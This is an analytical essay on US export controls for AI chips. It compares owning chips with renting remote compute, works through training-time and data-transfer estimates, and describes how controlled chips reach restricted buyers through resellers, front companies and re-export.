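# Chip possession and remote compute access in AI export controls

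## Owning AI chips and using their computing power

Export controls on AI chips require a licence to send the most powerful AI processors to certain countries. The United States introduced the present controls in October 2022, mainly targeting China, and has revised them several times since. They began as controls on physical goods. Someone has to ship a chip, so a licensing officer, a customs inspector or a wary supplier can stop it.

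A company can train an AI model on chips it does not own. Training requires the use of many chips for weeks or months, but a company in Shanghai can rent processors in Indonesia, send its program and data over the internet, and download the trained model when the work is done, without any chip crossing a border. A government that wants to slow another country's AI development therefore has to decide whether to deny it the chips, the use of chips, or both.

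According to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, the core argument for restricting rentals is that it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip but leave its computing power open to anyone with a network connection. US policy has moved in this direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents a new rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote use with the controls on shipment. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term US rules now use for AI, under an executive order.) Tan also reports the contrary view, that renting out chips lets the United States observe Chinese AI work and gives it some leverage over that work, while selling them would not.

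Both arguments treat possession and remote access as distinct. Possession means physical custody of chips by the restricted company or by someone who answers to it. Remote access means using chips over a network without custody of them. In practice, each consists of several powers, and contracts and technology can divide those powers in ways that make possession and remote access hard to tell apart.

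### Chips, compute and trained models

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. The H100, a Hopper chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, is the usual standard of comparison.

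"Compute" means computing power, or the amount of calculation done with it. The unit for the amount is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a training run the total is roughly

$$C = N \times P \times u \times T$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* the peak number of operations each can do per second, *u* the share of that peak which the run achieves, and *T* its length in seconds. Take 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, running at 40% of peak for 100 days. That comes to about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Neither the owner of the chips nor their address enters the formula, so a tenant with the same machines for the same 100 days gets the same calculation done. Ownership bears on *T*. An owner can start the next run, and the one after it, for as long as the hardware works,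 while a tenant has to stop when the contract does.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until its outputs fit the training data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. Training produces a file containing the weights, and whoever has the file can run the model on any suitable hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training therefore uses a large amount of compute once, and the finished model can run without the chips that trained it. Inference uses compute for every answer, for as long as the model has users.

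Chips for this work are housed in data centres, buildings with the power, cooling and network connections that thousands of servers need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on what regulators could ask of companies that supply compute, says that the clusters behind leading models had thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators. With the technology of the time, a large training run needed its chips in one place. This favoured very large data centres, whose owners sell customers the use of their machines over a network, an arrangement called cloud computing. A third-country data centre is one outside both the United States and the restricted country.

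Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The figure is based on specifications, and real performance can differ, for instance because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data. It also measures capacity, not use, so a thousand idle H100s still count as a thousand H100-equivalents.

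Even without export controls, the companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. All except Meta are major cloud companies that rent part of it out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI has drawn its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, though both have shown interest in investing in their own. Two of the world's leading AI developers thus reached that position largely on other companies' chips. But both rent from companies in their own country, so their example is weaker evidence of how secure access is for a developer that the cloud company's government regards as a rival.

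### Export licences and restricted companies

A US export licence is permission to send a listed item to a particular recipient, usually for a stated use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the lists, decides on applications and enforces the rules, under powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The list of controlled items gives each type of item a classification number and a technical description; advanced AI chips are 3A090. The main technical measure for these chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The controls also apply after the first sale, when someone sends a chip from one foreign country to another or transfers it to a new user within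 a country.

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country. That group covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore restricted. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a presumption that it would deny applications to ship advanced chips to such destinations. In the same document, BIS asked the public whether sellers could get the information needed to determine where a foreign customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.

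### Five arrangements

A restricted company can benefit from AI chips in at least five ways. It can keep them in its home country. It can own them abroad through a subsidiary. It can lease a whole cluster for years, with full administrative control of the machines. It can rent capacity by the hour or hand a training job to a managed service. It can also use a model that someone else has trained.

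These arrangements differ in who has custody of the chips, who owns them, who decides what runs on them, who besides the user can see what runs, and who can end the use. The table shows what is typical, but individual contracts can change this.

| Arrangement | Custody | Ownership | Decides what runs | Can see it | Can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held in the restricted country | The restricted company or a local operator | The restricted company | The restricted company | Its own government | The company and its own government |
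| Chips owned abroad through a subsidiary | The subsidiary, often in a landlord's building | The subsidiary, and through it the parent | The parent | The landlord, from power and traffic; the host state, if it inspects | The parent; the landlord, by cutting the power; the host state, by seizure |
| Whole cluster leased for years | The operator abroad | The operator or its financiers | The customer | The operator, mostly from outside the machines | The operator, under the contract or in breach of it; the host state |
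| Hourly rental or managed training | The cloud provider | The cloud provider or its own lessor | The customer, within the provider's terms | The provider, in more detail on a managed service | The provider, at short notice |
| Finished model only | The model's developer or its cloud host | The developer or its cloud host | The developer chooses the model, the user the requests | The developer, down to each request and answer | The developer, account by account |

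Holding chips at home and holding them through a foreign subsidiary are both possession, and US licensing has treated the two alike for advanced chips since 2023. The location can still matter a good deal, because the subsidiary's servers are under the jurisdiction of another state, which can inspect or seize them. The servers are often in a co-location centre, where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling for other people's machines. But the subsidiary's own staff can remove a server and truck it away, which a cloud customer's staff can't do in a well-run facility.

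The rented arrangements follow a standard division of cloud services into three levels. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, wrote the usual definitions for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) supplies processing, storage and networks, on which the customer can run any software it likes, including its own operating system.
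- Platform as a service (PaaS) lets the customer run its own applications with languages and tools that the provider supports. A managed training service, where the customer submits a model and data and the provider looks after the machines, belongs at this level.
- Software as a service (SaaS) gives the customer the use of the provider's own application, such as web-based email or a chatbot.

At all three levels, the customer does not manage or control the underlying hardware. Whole-cluster leases and ordinary server rentals both resemble infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Bare-metal rental gives the customer the deepest access, providing entire physical servers without a layer of the provider's software between the customer and the machine.

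Providers can see more when customers control less of the system. On bare metal, the provider can see electricity use, network traffic and hours of use. On a managed service, the provider's own software runs the job. When the customer only uses a finished model, every request passes through the developer's systems. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference, and measure the compute each consumes, from information they already have. They would need additional methods to confirm what code or data a customer uses. The table shows what providers can see, but many may not use that ability. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy.

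These levels matter when drafting a control. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on the bill from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objects that the Senate text covers only IaaS. That text would cover a company that trains a model on rented bare servers, but not if the company trained the same model on a managed platform. The House text appears to extend to SaaS, which would bring in the use of finished models. Controls on such use are already a realistic prospect. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter left unclear whether answering a foreign user's requests without moving the weights counted as an export, and Anthropic shut off access to the models anyway. The episode at least confirms the last entry in the table, since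 a developer can end the use of its model without touching the chips.

Export law already contains one case that treats control of an object separately from its location. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, in the text of January 2025, defines an export in general as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. For spacecraft, an export also occurs when someone in the United States transfers registration, control or ownership to certain foreign persons, presumably because a satellite's position in orbit reveals little about who commands it. There was no such clause for chips, although a server in Johor rented by a tenant in Hangzhou is in much the same situation.

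A Chinese company that lawfully buys chips might rent them to another company that could not have bought them. The January 2026 licence conditions, as printed in the Federal Register, therefore cover access as well as possession. The buyer in China must run strict know-your-customer checks, which establish who its users are and who owns them, and must prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

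### A five-year lease of a whole building

Suppose an operator in a third country fills a building with servers and leases all of it to one restricted company for five years. The company's engineers hold the administrator passwords, while the operator's staff replace failed parts and keep the cooling running. A five-year term is realistic, since Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years.

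It is hard to say whether a fixed block of servers with a single tenant is a cloud service. The NIST definition, by Mell and Grance, has five essential characteristics: customers can help themselves to capacity on demand, reach it over a network from ordinary devices, share a common pool with others, expand and shrink their use quickly, and have that use metered. Simmon (2018), in *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145*, explains that a service qualifies only if the provider can offer all five. The single-tenant block seems to fail on sharing and on expansion. But Mell and Grance also recognise a "private cloud", which serves one organisation exclusively and which a third party may own and run on its own site. The tenant's departments would then be the customers who share the pool. Simmon concedes that such classifications are not always definitive.

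This matters because the Senate bill takes its definition of IaaS from NIST. An operator with one tenant could argue that it leases equipment and provides no cloud service, even while the tenant trains exactly the models the bill is about.

AI hardware generally lasts several years, though Epoch AI notes that the exact figure is disputed. A five-year lease may therefore cover most of a chip's working life and nearly all of the time it is competitive. The operator keeps title to the servers, but they are old by the time the lease ends. During the lease, the tenant decides what runs on them, and the operator can see little of it. The operator does keep custody of the machines and can switch them off.

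How well an operator's control over the chips works as a safeguard depends on whether the operator is independent of its tenant. An operator with a single customer, whose rent repays the operator's bank loans, would ruin itself by cutting that customer off, and would probably do so only on a government's order. If the tenant also chooses the guards and technicians who have custody of the chips, they answer to the tenant, and the tenant possesses the chips whatever the contract says. An inspector trying to classify such a building would learn more from its staffing than from the deed of ownership. The inspector could check who employs the people with keys to the server halls, who has to approve the removal of a machine, and whether the operator keeps an administrative account that the tenant cannot delete.

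### Chips in China that need a foreign key

In the reverse arrangement, a Chinese company would buy chips and install them in China, but each chip would run only while its foreign supplier kept renewing a digital key.

Such a lock could use a protected circuit on the chip that stores the supplier's public key, a number that anyone may know. Each month the supplier would use the matching private key, which it never gives out, to sign a short message containing the chip's serial number and an expiry date. The circuit would check the signature and let the chip run at full speed until that date. If no new message arrived, the chip would stop or slow down. The Chinese company would own and hold the chip and decide what runs on it, but the supplier abroad could end its use, as it could with a rental.

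A supplier that can withhold a chip's license keys has less control than a cloud provider. The supplier learns nothing about the workload from sending out keys. It could demand reports before each renewal, but the reports would come from the company it is trying to check. The owner also has physical possession of the locked chip, whereas a cloud provider can close an account on machines in its own facilities. The owner has years to take the package apart, feed it a false clock or probe its firmware, and a flaw found in one chip may unlock every chip of that design. The supplier still keeps more control than it would after an ordinary sale, but how much more depends on the engineering.

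In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for proposals on chips that could be exempt from the controls because of restrictions built into the hardware. Its example was a set of up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data freely with each other, but at no more than one gigabyte per second, in at least one direction, with anything outside the set. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, and tamperproof hardware would protect the private keys. The buyer could train small and medium-sized models on such a set, but joining many sets for a large training run would be very difficult. The supplier would keep some control over what the buyer runs but could not cut off the buyer's use.

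In a December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its export controls on software keys that allow the use of items such as software tools. A buyer may already have the tool on its own computers and still depend on a key that export law regulates. Monthly keys for chips would raise a similar issue, except that the buyer of a chip holds a physical object it can attack in a laboratory.

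### A model trained to order

In the last case, the restricted company sends a training program and a dataset to a contractor in a third country. The contractor has no Chinese parent company and owns its accelerators. It runs the job and sends back the weights, so the restricted company never accesses the chips, even over a network.

The contractor is the answer to all or nearly all of the five questions when they are asked about the chips. It owns and holds them, can see everything, and can stop the run at any time. Yet the customer receives the same file it would have had if it had rented the machines and done the work itself. Once the customer has the file, the contractor's control over its chips has no effect on the model.

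Such orders vary widely. A contractor might run the customer's code line by line, so that the customer still decides what runs. It might receive only a description of what the model should be able to do, and design the rest. Or it might sell the weights of a model it had already trained for its own purposes. This last case is close to that of a developer who puts a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download, which nobody would call remote access to chips. It is not obvious at what point in this range the customer is buying a product rather than compute.

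The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November 2026, seems to cover contractors that only run programs for restricted companies. It applies to data centres that provide "direct or indirect access" to significant computing power "to or for" a restricted company. Such a contractor is computing for its customer even if the customer has no login. It is harder to say that a developer is computing for a Chinese buyer when it trains a model on its own account and finds the buyer a year later.

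A control could also apply to the model weights themselves. In January 2025, the United States created a list entry for certain model weights as part of a wider rule on the spread of AI technology, which BIS never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the November rule, reports that the rule removed that entry. The training run is therefore the main point at which regulators can intervene under the new rule, and they may have less time than the full length of the run. Developers routinely save copies of the weights during training, so a customer that receives a copy every night loses at most a day's work if someone stops the job.

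## Which AI work can be done on chips in another country

The argument for treating remote access like possession of chips rests on three premises:

- The purpose of the controls is to deny China what computation produces, above all advanced AI models. Chips matter only as the means of producing them.
- A rented chip does the same computation as an owned one.
- The customer can take the product home, because a trained model is a file of weights.

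The US government's stated purpose now supports the argument. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the new restrictions would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for each visitor to a website, because it considered them less of a threat. That exemption makes sense only if the government is worried about what the chips are used to produce. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as a step towards "keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands", although customers who rent chips remotely never possess them.

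Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agrees that remote access and possession are much the same for developing AI. He testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls on 3 December 2026. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by listing remote access alongside smuggling as a way round the rules. Senator Katie Britt then asked whether the AI capabilities a Chinese company could develop by remotely using Nvidia chips in Singapore would differ meaningfully from those it could develop if it possessed the chips. "There's largely no difference," Huang replied, according to IANS's *Huang tells Senate there is 'largely no difference'* (2026). He added that remote access was "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole.

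That reply accepts that rented chips do the same work, but disputes that the earlier policy was ever meant to prevent it. The evidence about the policy's intent is mixed. Tan notes that BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to its chip export licences and chose not to, probably because officials did not yet see an imminent threat. But *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, quotes Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, as saying that officials were "consistently concerned about" remote access. Officials evidently knew about remote access and allowed it, but that does not mean they wanted it.

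Jensen Huang also has money at stake. Nvidia sells to the data centres that serve Chinese customers, and if renting and owning chips are equivalent, that is as good a reason to sell chips to China as to stop the rentals. When Britt asked about the downside of changing the policy, Huang answered that the opposite would be "decoupling". He said there was "largely no difference" in response to a narrow question about the capabilities a company can develop. His answer doesn't cover whether an army could use rented chips, or what happens to the customer when the rental ends.

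### How long a rented cluster takes to train a model

Pre-training is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. A common estimate is that this takes six floating-point operations per active parameter per token. A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Two of the six operations are used to make the prediction, and four to calculate how to correct the weights.

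DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient yardstick. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Now take 2,300 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has been using about that many Blackwells in Indonesia. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (Nvidia often advertises twice that, but the higher figure applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern.) If the run achieves 40% of the peak, its length is

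$$T = \frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2300 \times (2.25 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 18 days. The 40% is slightly generous. DeepSeek's own run took about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, which works out at 35% of their 16-bit peak. At that rate the B200s would need 21 days. On the other hand, a B200 can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so a developer that made good use of them could finish sooner.

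A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is about 150 times as large, roughly the scale of the largest runs for which outside analysts had estimates at the end of 2025. On the same 2,300 chips, it would take more than seven years, by which time both the model and the chips would be obsolete. The leading American developers do not publish the training compute of their 2026 models, but some of those runs were probably larger.

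The next table adds two larger clusters. Tan reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, made a deal with a Japanese provider to use 15,000 B200s. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, estimates that ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, will be renting 60,000 top Blackwell chips inside the United States by the end of 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, gives the range for that estimate as 10,000 to 200,000 and adds that some of the chips may not be for Chinese AI development. The calculation treats every chip as a B200 and every cluster as a single machine.

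| Number of B200s | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 18 days | 7.7 years |
| 15,000 | 3 days | 14 months |
| 60,000 | 17 hours | 3.5 months |

Tan writes that INF Tech's cluster is large enough to fine-tune, or adjust, existing frontier models but orders of magnitude too small to train new ones. This is broadly right for a model at the 2025 frontier, though "orders of magnitude" slightly overstates the gap. Completing 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days would take about 64,000 B200s, 28 times as many as INF Tech has.

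The claim is wrong for new models in general. Those 2,300 chips could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size from scratch in 18 days. DeepSeek built its R1 chatbot on V3, and R1's release in January 2025 shook the global technology market (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). V3's standard is now two years old, and the 18 days exclude the experiments and failed attempts that come before a successful run. Even so, a start-up with such a cluster can do much more than refine other people's models.

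The distance between the chips affects these times, but the engineers' location does not. In ordinary training, all the chips work on a batch of text together and then combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next batch. With batches as large as those DeepSeek used for V3, the 2,300 B200s would finish one about every seven seconds. The corrections for 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 1.3 terabytes, and sending that much to a second site at 10 gigabits per second takes 18 minutes. A company that rents half its chips in Johor and half in Jakarta therefore can't simply run them as one cluster. Researchers have trained smaller models with methods that combine the corrections only once every few hundred batches, which makes the delay bearable. Tan warns that foreign companies could spread frontier training over several sites to hide its scale. They would have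 to lose some efficiency or rely on methods that have been tested less at that size.

### What has to cross the border

For pre-training, the customer has to get the training text to the rented machines and the weights back. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is roughly 60 terabytes at about four bytes of text per token. The customer may not have to send all of it, because much training text comes from the public web and the rented machines can download that directly. The weights are far smaller, about one terabyte for a model with a trillion parameters.

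Moving a training run to other machines partway through requires a larger file than the weights alone. The file also holds running averages of past corrections to the weights, and it stores everything at higher precision. At 12 bytes per parameter, the full state of a trillion-parameter run is 12 terabytes.

| What moves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
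|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text on DeepSeek-V3's scale | 60 TB | 56 days | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
| Full state of an unfinished run | 12 TB | 11 days | 27 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Finished weights | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

These times hold only if the customer has the whole connection to itself and it never slows down. Pictures and video take up far more space than text, so uploading them can be an obstacle.

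One Chinese company got round that obstacle by flying its data to Malaysia. Huang and Lin report that in early March 2025, four engineers flew there from Beijing, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers loaded the data there to train a model. They took home several hundred gigabytes, about what an ordinary laptop can store, including the model's parameters.

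Servers usually hold eight chips each, so 300 servers would hold 2,400. The report does not give the chip type, but if they were H100s, a training run on the scale of DeepSeek-V3's would take about 40 days.

The engineers flew because they reckoned that sending the data over the internet could take months. At 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes takes 74 days to send, so their connection was presumably about that slow, or slower. Carrying the drives on a two-day journey moves the same data at an average of 3.7 gigabits per second. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a total of 4.8 petabytes, which treats 80 terabytes as the amount on each drive. No hard drive on sale at the time held even half that much, so 80 terabytes in total is far more likely.

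Before the data went abroad, the company's engineers spent more than eight weeks in China preparing it and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be hard afterward. A team with its own cluster on site would have started sooner and fixed problems as they arose.

The company also tried to hide what it was doing. Its engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, after carrying them in one the previous year. The company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit chip users more strictly, the data centre asked it to switch to a Malaysian entity, so it registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Jensen Huang told the senators that it is "nearly impossible" for a chip company to know its end users several layers down the supply chain,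 and IANS quotes him as saying that Nvidia has no system for doing so.

The engineers had no chips in their luggage on either journey. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law. But according to Fortune, it also said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions.

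### Other kinds of work

Pre-training suits remote access unusually well because it is one long job whose output fits on a disk. Tan says the cloud can also be used for intelligence analysis and most commercial work, as well as for training frontier models, but that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need physical chips. Whether a task can be done remotely depends on how far its data has to travel, how long each message is delayed, how secret the work must be, and how much harm would result if someone cut off the machines.

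| Task | Distance | Delay | Secrecy | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A problem for very large datasets | Hardly matters | Trade secrets | Loses the work since the last saved copy |
| Reinforcement learning | Small, if the job runs in one place | Hardly matters | Trade secrets | Loses the work since the last saved copy |
| Serving millions of users | Small | Barely noticeable | Users' personal data | Stops the service at once |
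| Classified military work | Depends on the data | Seldom matters | Decisive | Serious in a crisis |
| Weapons that compute on the spot | Decisive | Decisive | Matters | Decisive |
| Learning from the hardware | Decisive | Irrelevant | Matters little | Matters little |

Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training. The model attempts problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts often takes most of the compute. The problems and scoring programs can be far smaller than a pre-training dataset, so they can be sent over the internet rather than flown to the other country.

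A developer can also split this work between countries more easily than pre-training. The machines that generate attempts need a fresh copy of the weights from time to time, rather than an exchange of data every few seconds. Sending the weights of a one-terabyte model takes 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and the machines can keep working with a slightly old copy while they wait. A Chinese company could therefore generate attempts on its own chips at home and rent only the machines that adjust the weights. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how many chips it has at home.

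A developer can run a finished model for its users on chips in another country, because the distance adds little delay and the traffic needs little bandwidth. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and light in a glass fibre makes the round trip in 38 milliseconds. Real cables take longer routes, but even a 100-millisecond delay is hard to notice in a chatbot that often takes longer than that to produce its first word. Sending 50 tokens a second to each of a million people, at four bytes a token, takes 1.6 gigabits per second, plus some overhead.

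The main difficulty with serving users from rented chips in another country is that access may be interrupted. A training run can resume from its last saved copy on other machines, but a company that loses the cluster serving its users can't answer them until it replaces the capacity. Serving Chinese users from abroad also means sending their questions abroad, and Chinese law restricts the export of personal data. A company therefore has good reasons to train on rented chips in another country and serve its Chinese users from chips at home. It can serve them from many small groups of machines, each with a copy of the model, and the chips need not be the newest. Rogelberg notes that Chinese companies can legally import Nvidia's H20 and H200, both older than the Blackwells. For such a company, renting chips abroad and having chips at home complement each other, and cutting off one would hurt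 only part of its business.

Classified work seems to require possession of the chips. Tan observes that US surveillance law lets the government collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers, and suspects that Chinese companies rent in third countries partly for that reason. If those companies are wary of American machines, the Chinese military is unlikely to put its war plans on them, or on Nvidia servers in Malaysia. Nvidia's recent chips can use encryption to hide data from the machine's owner while processing it, but the customer then has to trust keys and firmware from Nvidia, an American company. Tan is right that the cloud is technically good enough for intelligence analysis, but others might be able to read secret intelligence processed there.

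Secrecy is less of a protection than it looks, however, because the secret part of the work can be small. Suppose a company trains a general model on rented chips abroad, using nothing secret, and the military then fine-tunes it at home on a billion tokens of classified documents, or roughly 750 million words. For a model like DeepSeek-V3 this takes

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

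which is about one fifteen-thousandth of the original training. A group of 128 H100s at 40% of their peak would need a little over an hour. The military does need to possess some chips for this, and more to run the model afterwards, but it can have the expensive part done abroad by people who never see a classified page.

A weapon in flight can't depend on a rented cluster. A drone moving at 30 metres per second covers three metres while a message makes a 100-millisecond round trip, and an enemy can cut off its access to the cluster by jamming the link. Drones therefore carry their own small, low-power processors, most of which fall far below the performance thresholds for data-centre chips. A B200 would be impractical on board because it draws about a kilowatt and sits in a server with heavy cooling. A developer can train a model on a rented cluster and then shrink it to fit a drone's processor.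 The military tasks that require possession of data-centre chips are those that need more computing power than a small processor provides but can't rely on a remote connection. For example, a command post might analyse radar and video on its own servers, and a few racks could handle much of that work.

The last task is learning from the hardware. A tenant with full control of a rented server can measure how fast the chip does each operation, study the supplier's software and gain experience of running large clusters, all of which is useful to a company that designs its own chips. But to see the circuits, engineers have to take the chip out of its package, grind it down layer by layer and photograph each layer under an electron microscope, which no data centre allows its tenants to do. Copying the design also requires a factory that can make it, which is the harder part. Studying the chip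 takes only one server, which is much easier to smuggle than the thousands needed for a large training run.

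## How controlled chips reach restricted buyers

A restricted company may need physical possession of chips for secret work or to serve users at home. If it has no licence to import them, it must get them from someone who could buy them lawfully. Chips often change hands several times between the designer and the data centre, so there are many possible sellers.

### The sales chain

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, and some through distributors and resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They usually work through resellers, which find the customers and take their orders. There are only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world.

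| Company | What it sells | Whom it usually deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chips, boards and complete systems | Server makers, distributors and the largest data-centre owners |
| Server maker | Servers, often with eight accelerators each | Distributors, resellers and large end customers |
| Distributor | Servers in bulk | Resellers |
| Reseller | Servers to a customer's order | Whoever places the order |
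| End customer | Computing power, if it is a cloud company | Its own users |

Each company knows who pays its invoices. It may also have a form naming the end customer, but that form has often come through other companies that profit from the sale. The designer therefore knows least about where its chips are when resellers are involved. It can also lose track of them after delivery, since a server can be moved out of an approved data centre. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's export records show cumulative shipments, not the chips in a building today, and that most companies are not required to keep inventory logs.

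### What a seller has to know

BIS can fine a company that ships controlled chips to a restricted destination without a licence, even if it was an honest mistake. But Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a distributor or reseller does with the chips unless they had "knowledge" that the buyer meant to divert them.

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. To get a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

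BIS's guidance to exporters applies this standard through "red flags", which are signs that a buyer may not be what it claims to be. Examples are a product that doesn't suit the buyer's line of business, a buyer with little business history, and a buyer that turns down routine installation or maintenance. A seller that notices a red flag has to inquire before going ahead. It also must not "self-blind" by cutting itself off from information that would otherwise reach it. If a sales manager tells staff not to let customers discuss what the servers are for, the company can't use its ignorance as a defence.

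Without a red flag, however, the guidance lets a seller rely on what the customer says. The standard is strict for sellers that ignore evidence but has traditionally been much less strict for those that never come across any. In a long sales chain, most of the evidence stays with the reseller, and a distributor may see only a familiar trading partner and an order of normal size.

Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia has no system for identifying end users several layers down. That is probably not self-blinding, which means blocking information that would have arrived anyway. Avellar and Grunewald also consider it unfeasible to trace every chip through its full paper trail, but that does not excuse a seller from looking closely at a very large customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule goes further, requiring exporters to conduct "robust due diligence" on customers,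 including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in China and the other restricted countries.

Foreign resellers are liable too, and BIS can impose civil penalties on them by itself. The Justice Department generally needs a foreign country to extradite a suspect before it can put them on trial, and investigators may need that country's help just to see a reseller's records.

### Front companies, false end users and re-export

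A front company conceals who will own or control the chips. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS repeated that sales to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary need a licence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*. A front company that hides such a buyer can therefore break the rules even if no chips go to China.

A false end user is a company that declares the chips are for its own use and then passes them on. It may be a real business with a data centre, which makes it harder to detect than a shell company. In re-export, the chips go to a third country that can receive them lawfully and are then sent on to China. A single scheme can involve all of these. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to those countries.

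The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports that 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration have been charged in connection with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". It does not give the number of convictions, and it can't show how much smuggling investigators have missed.

### The Super Micro indictment

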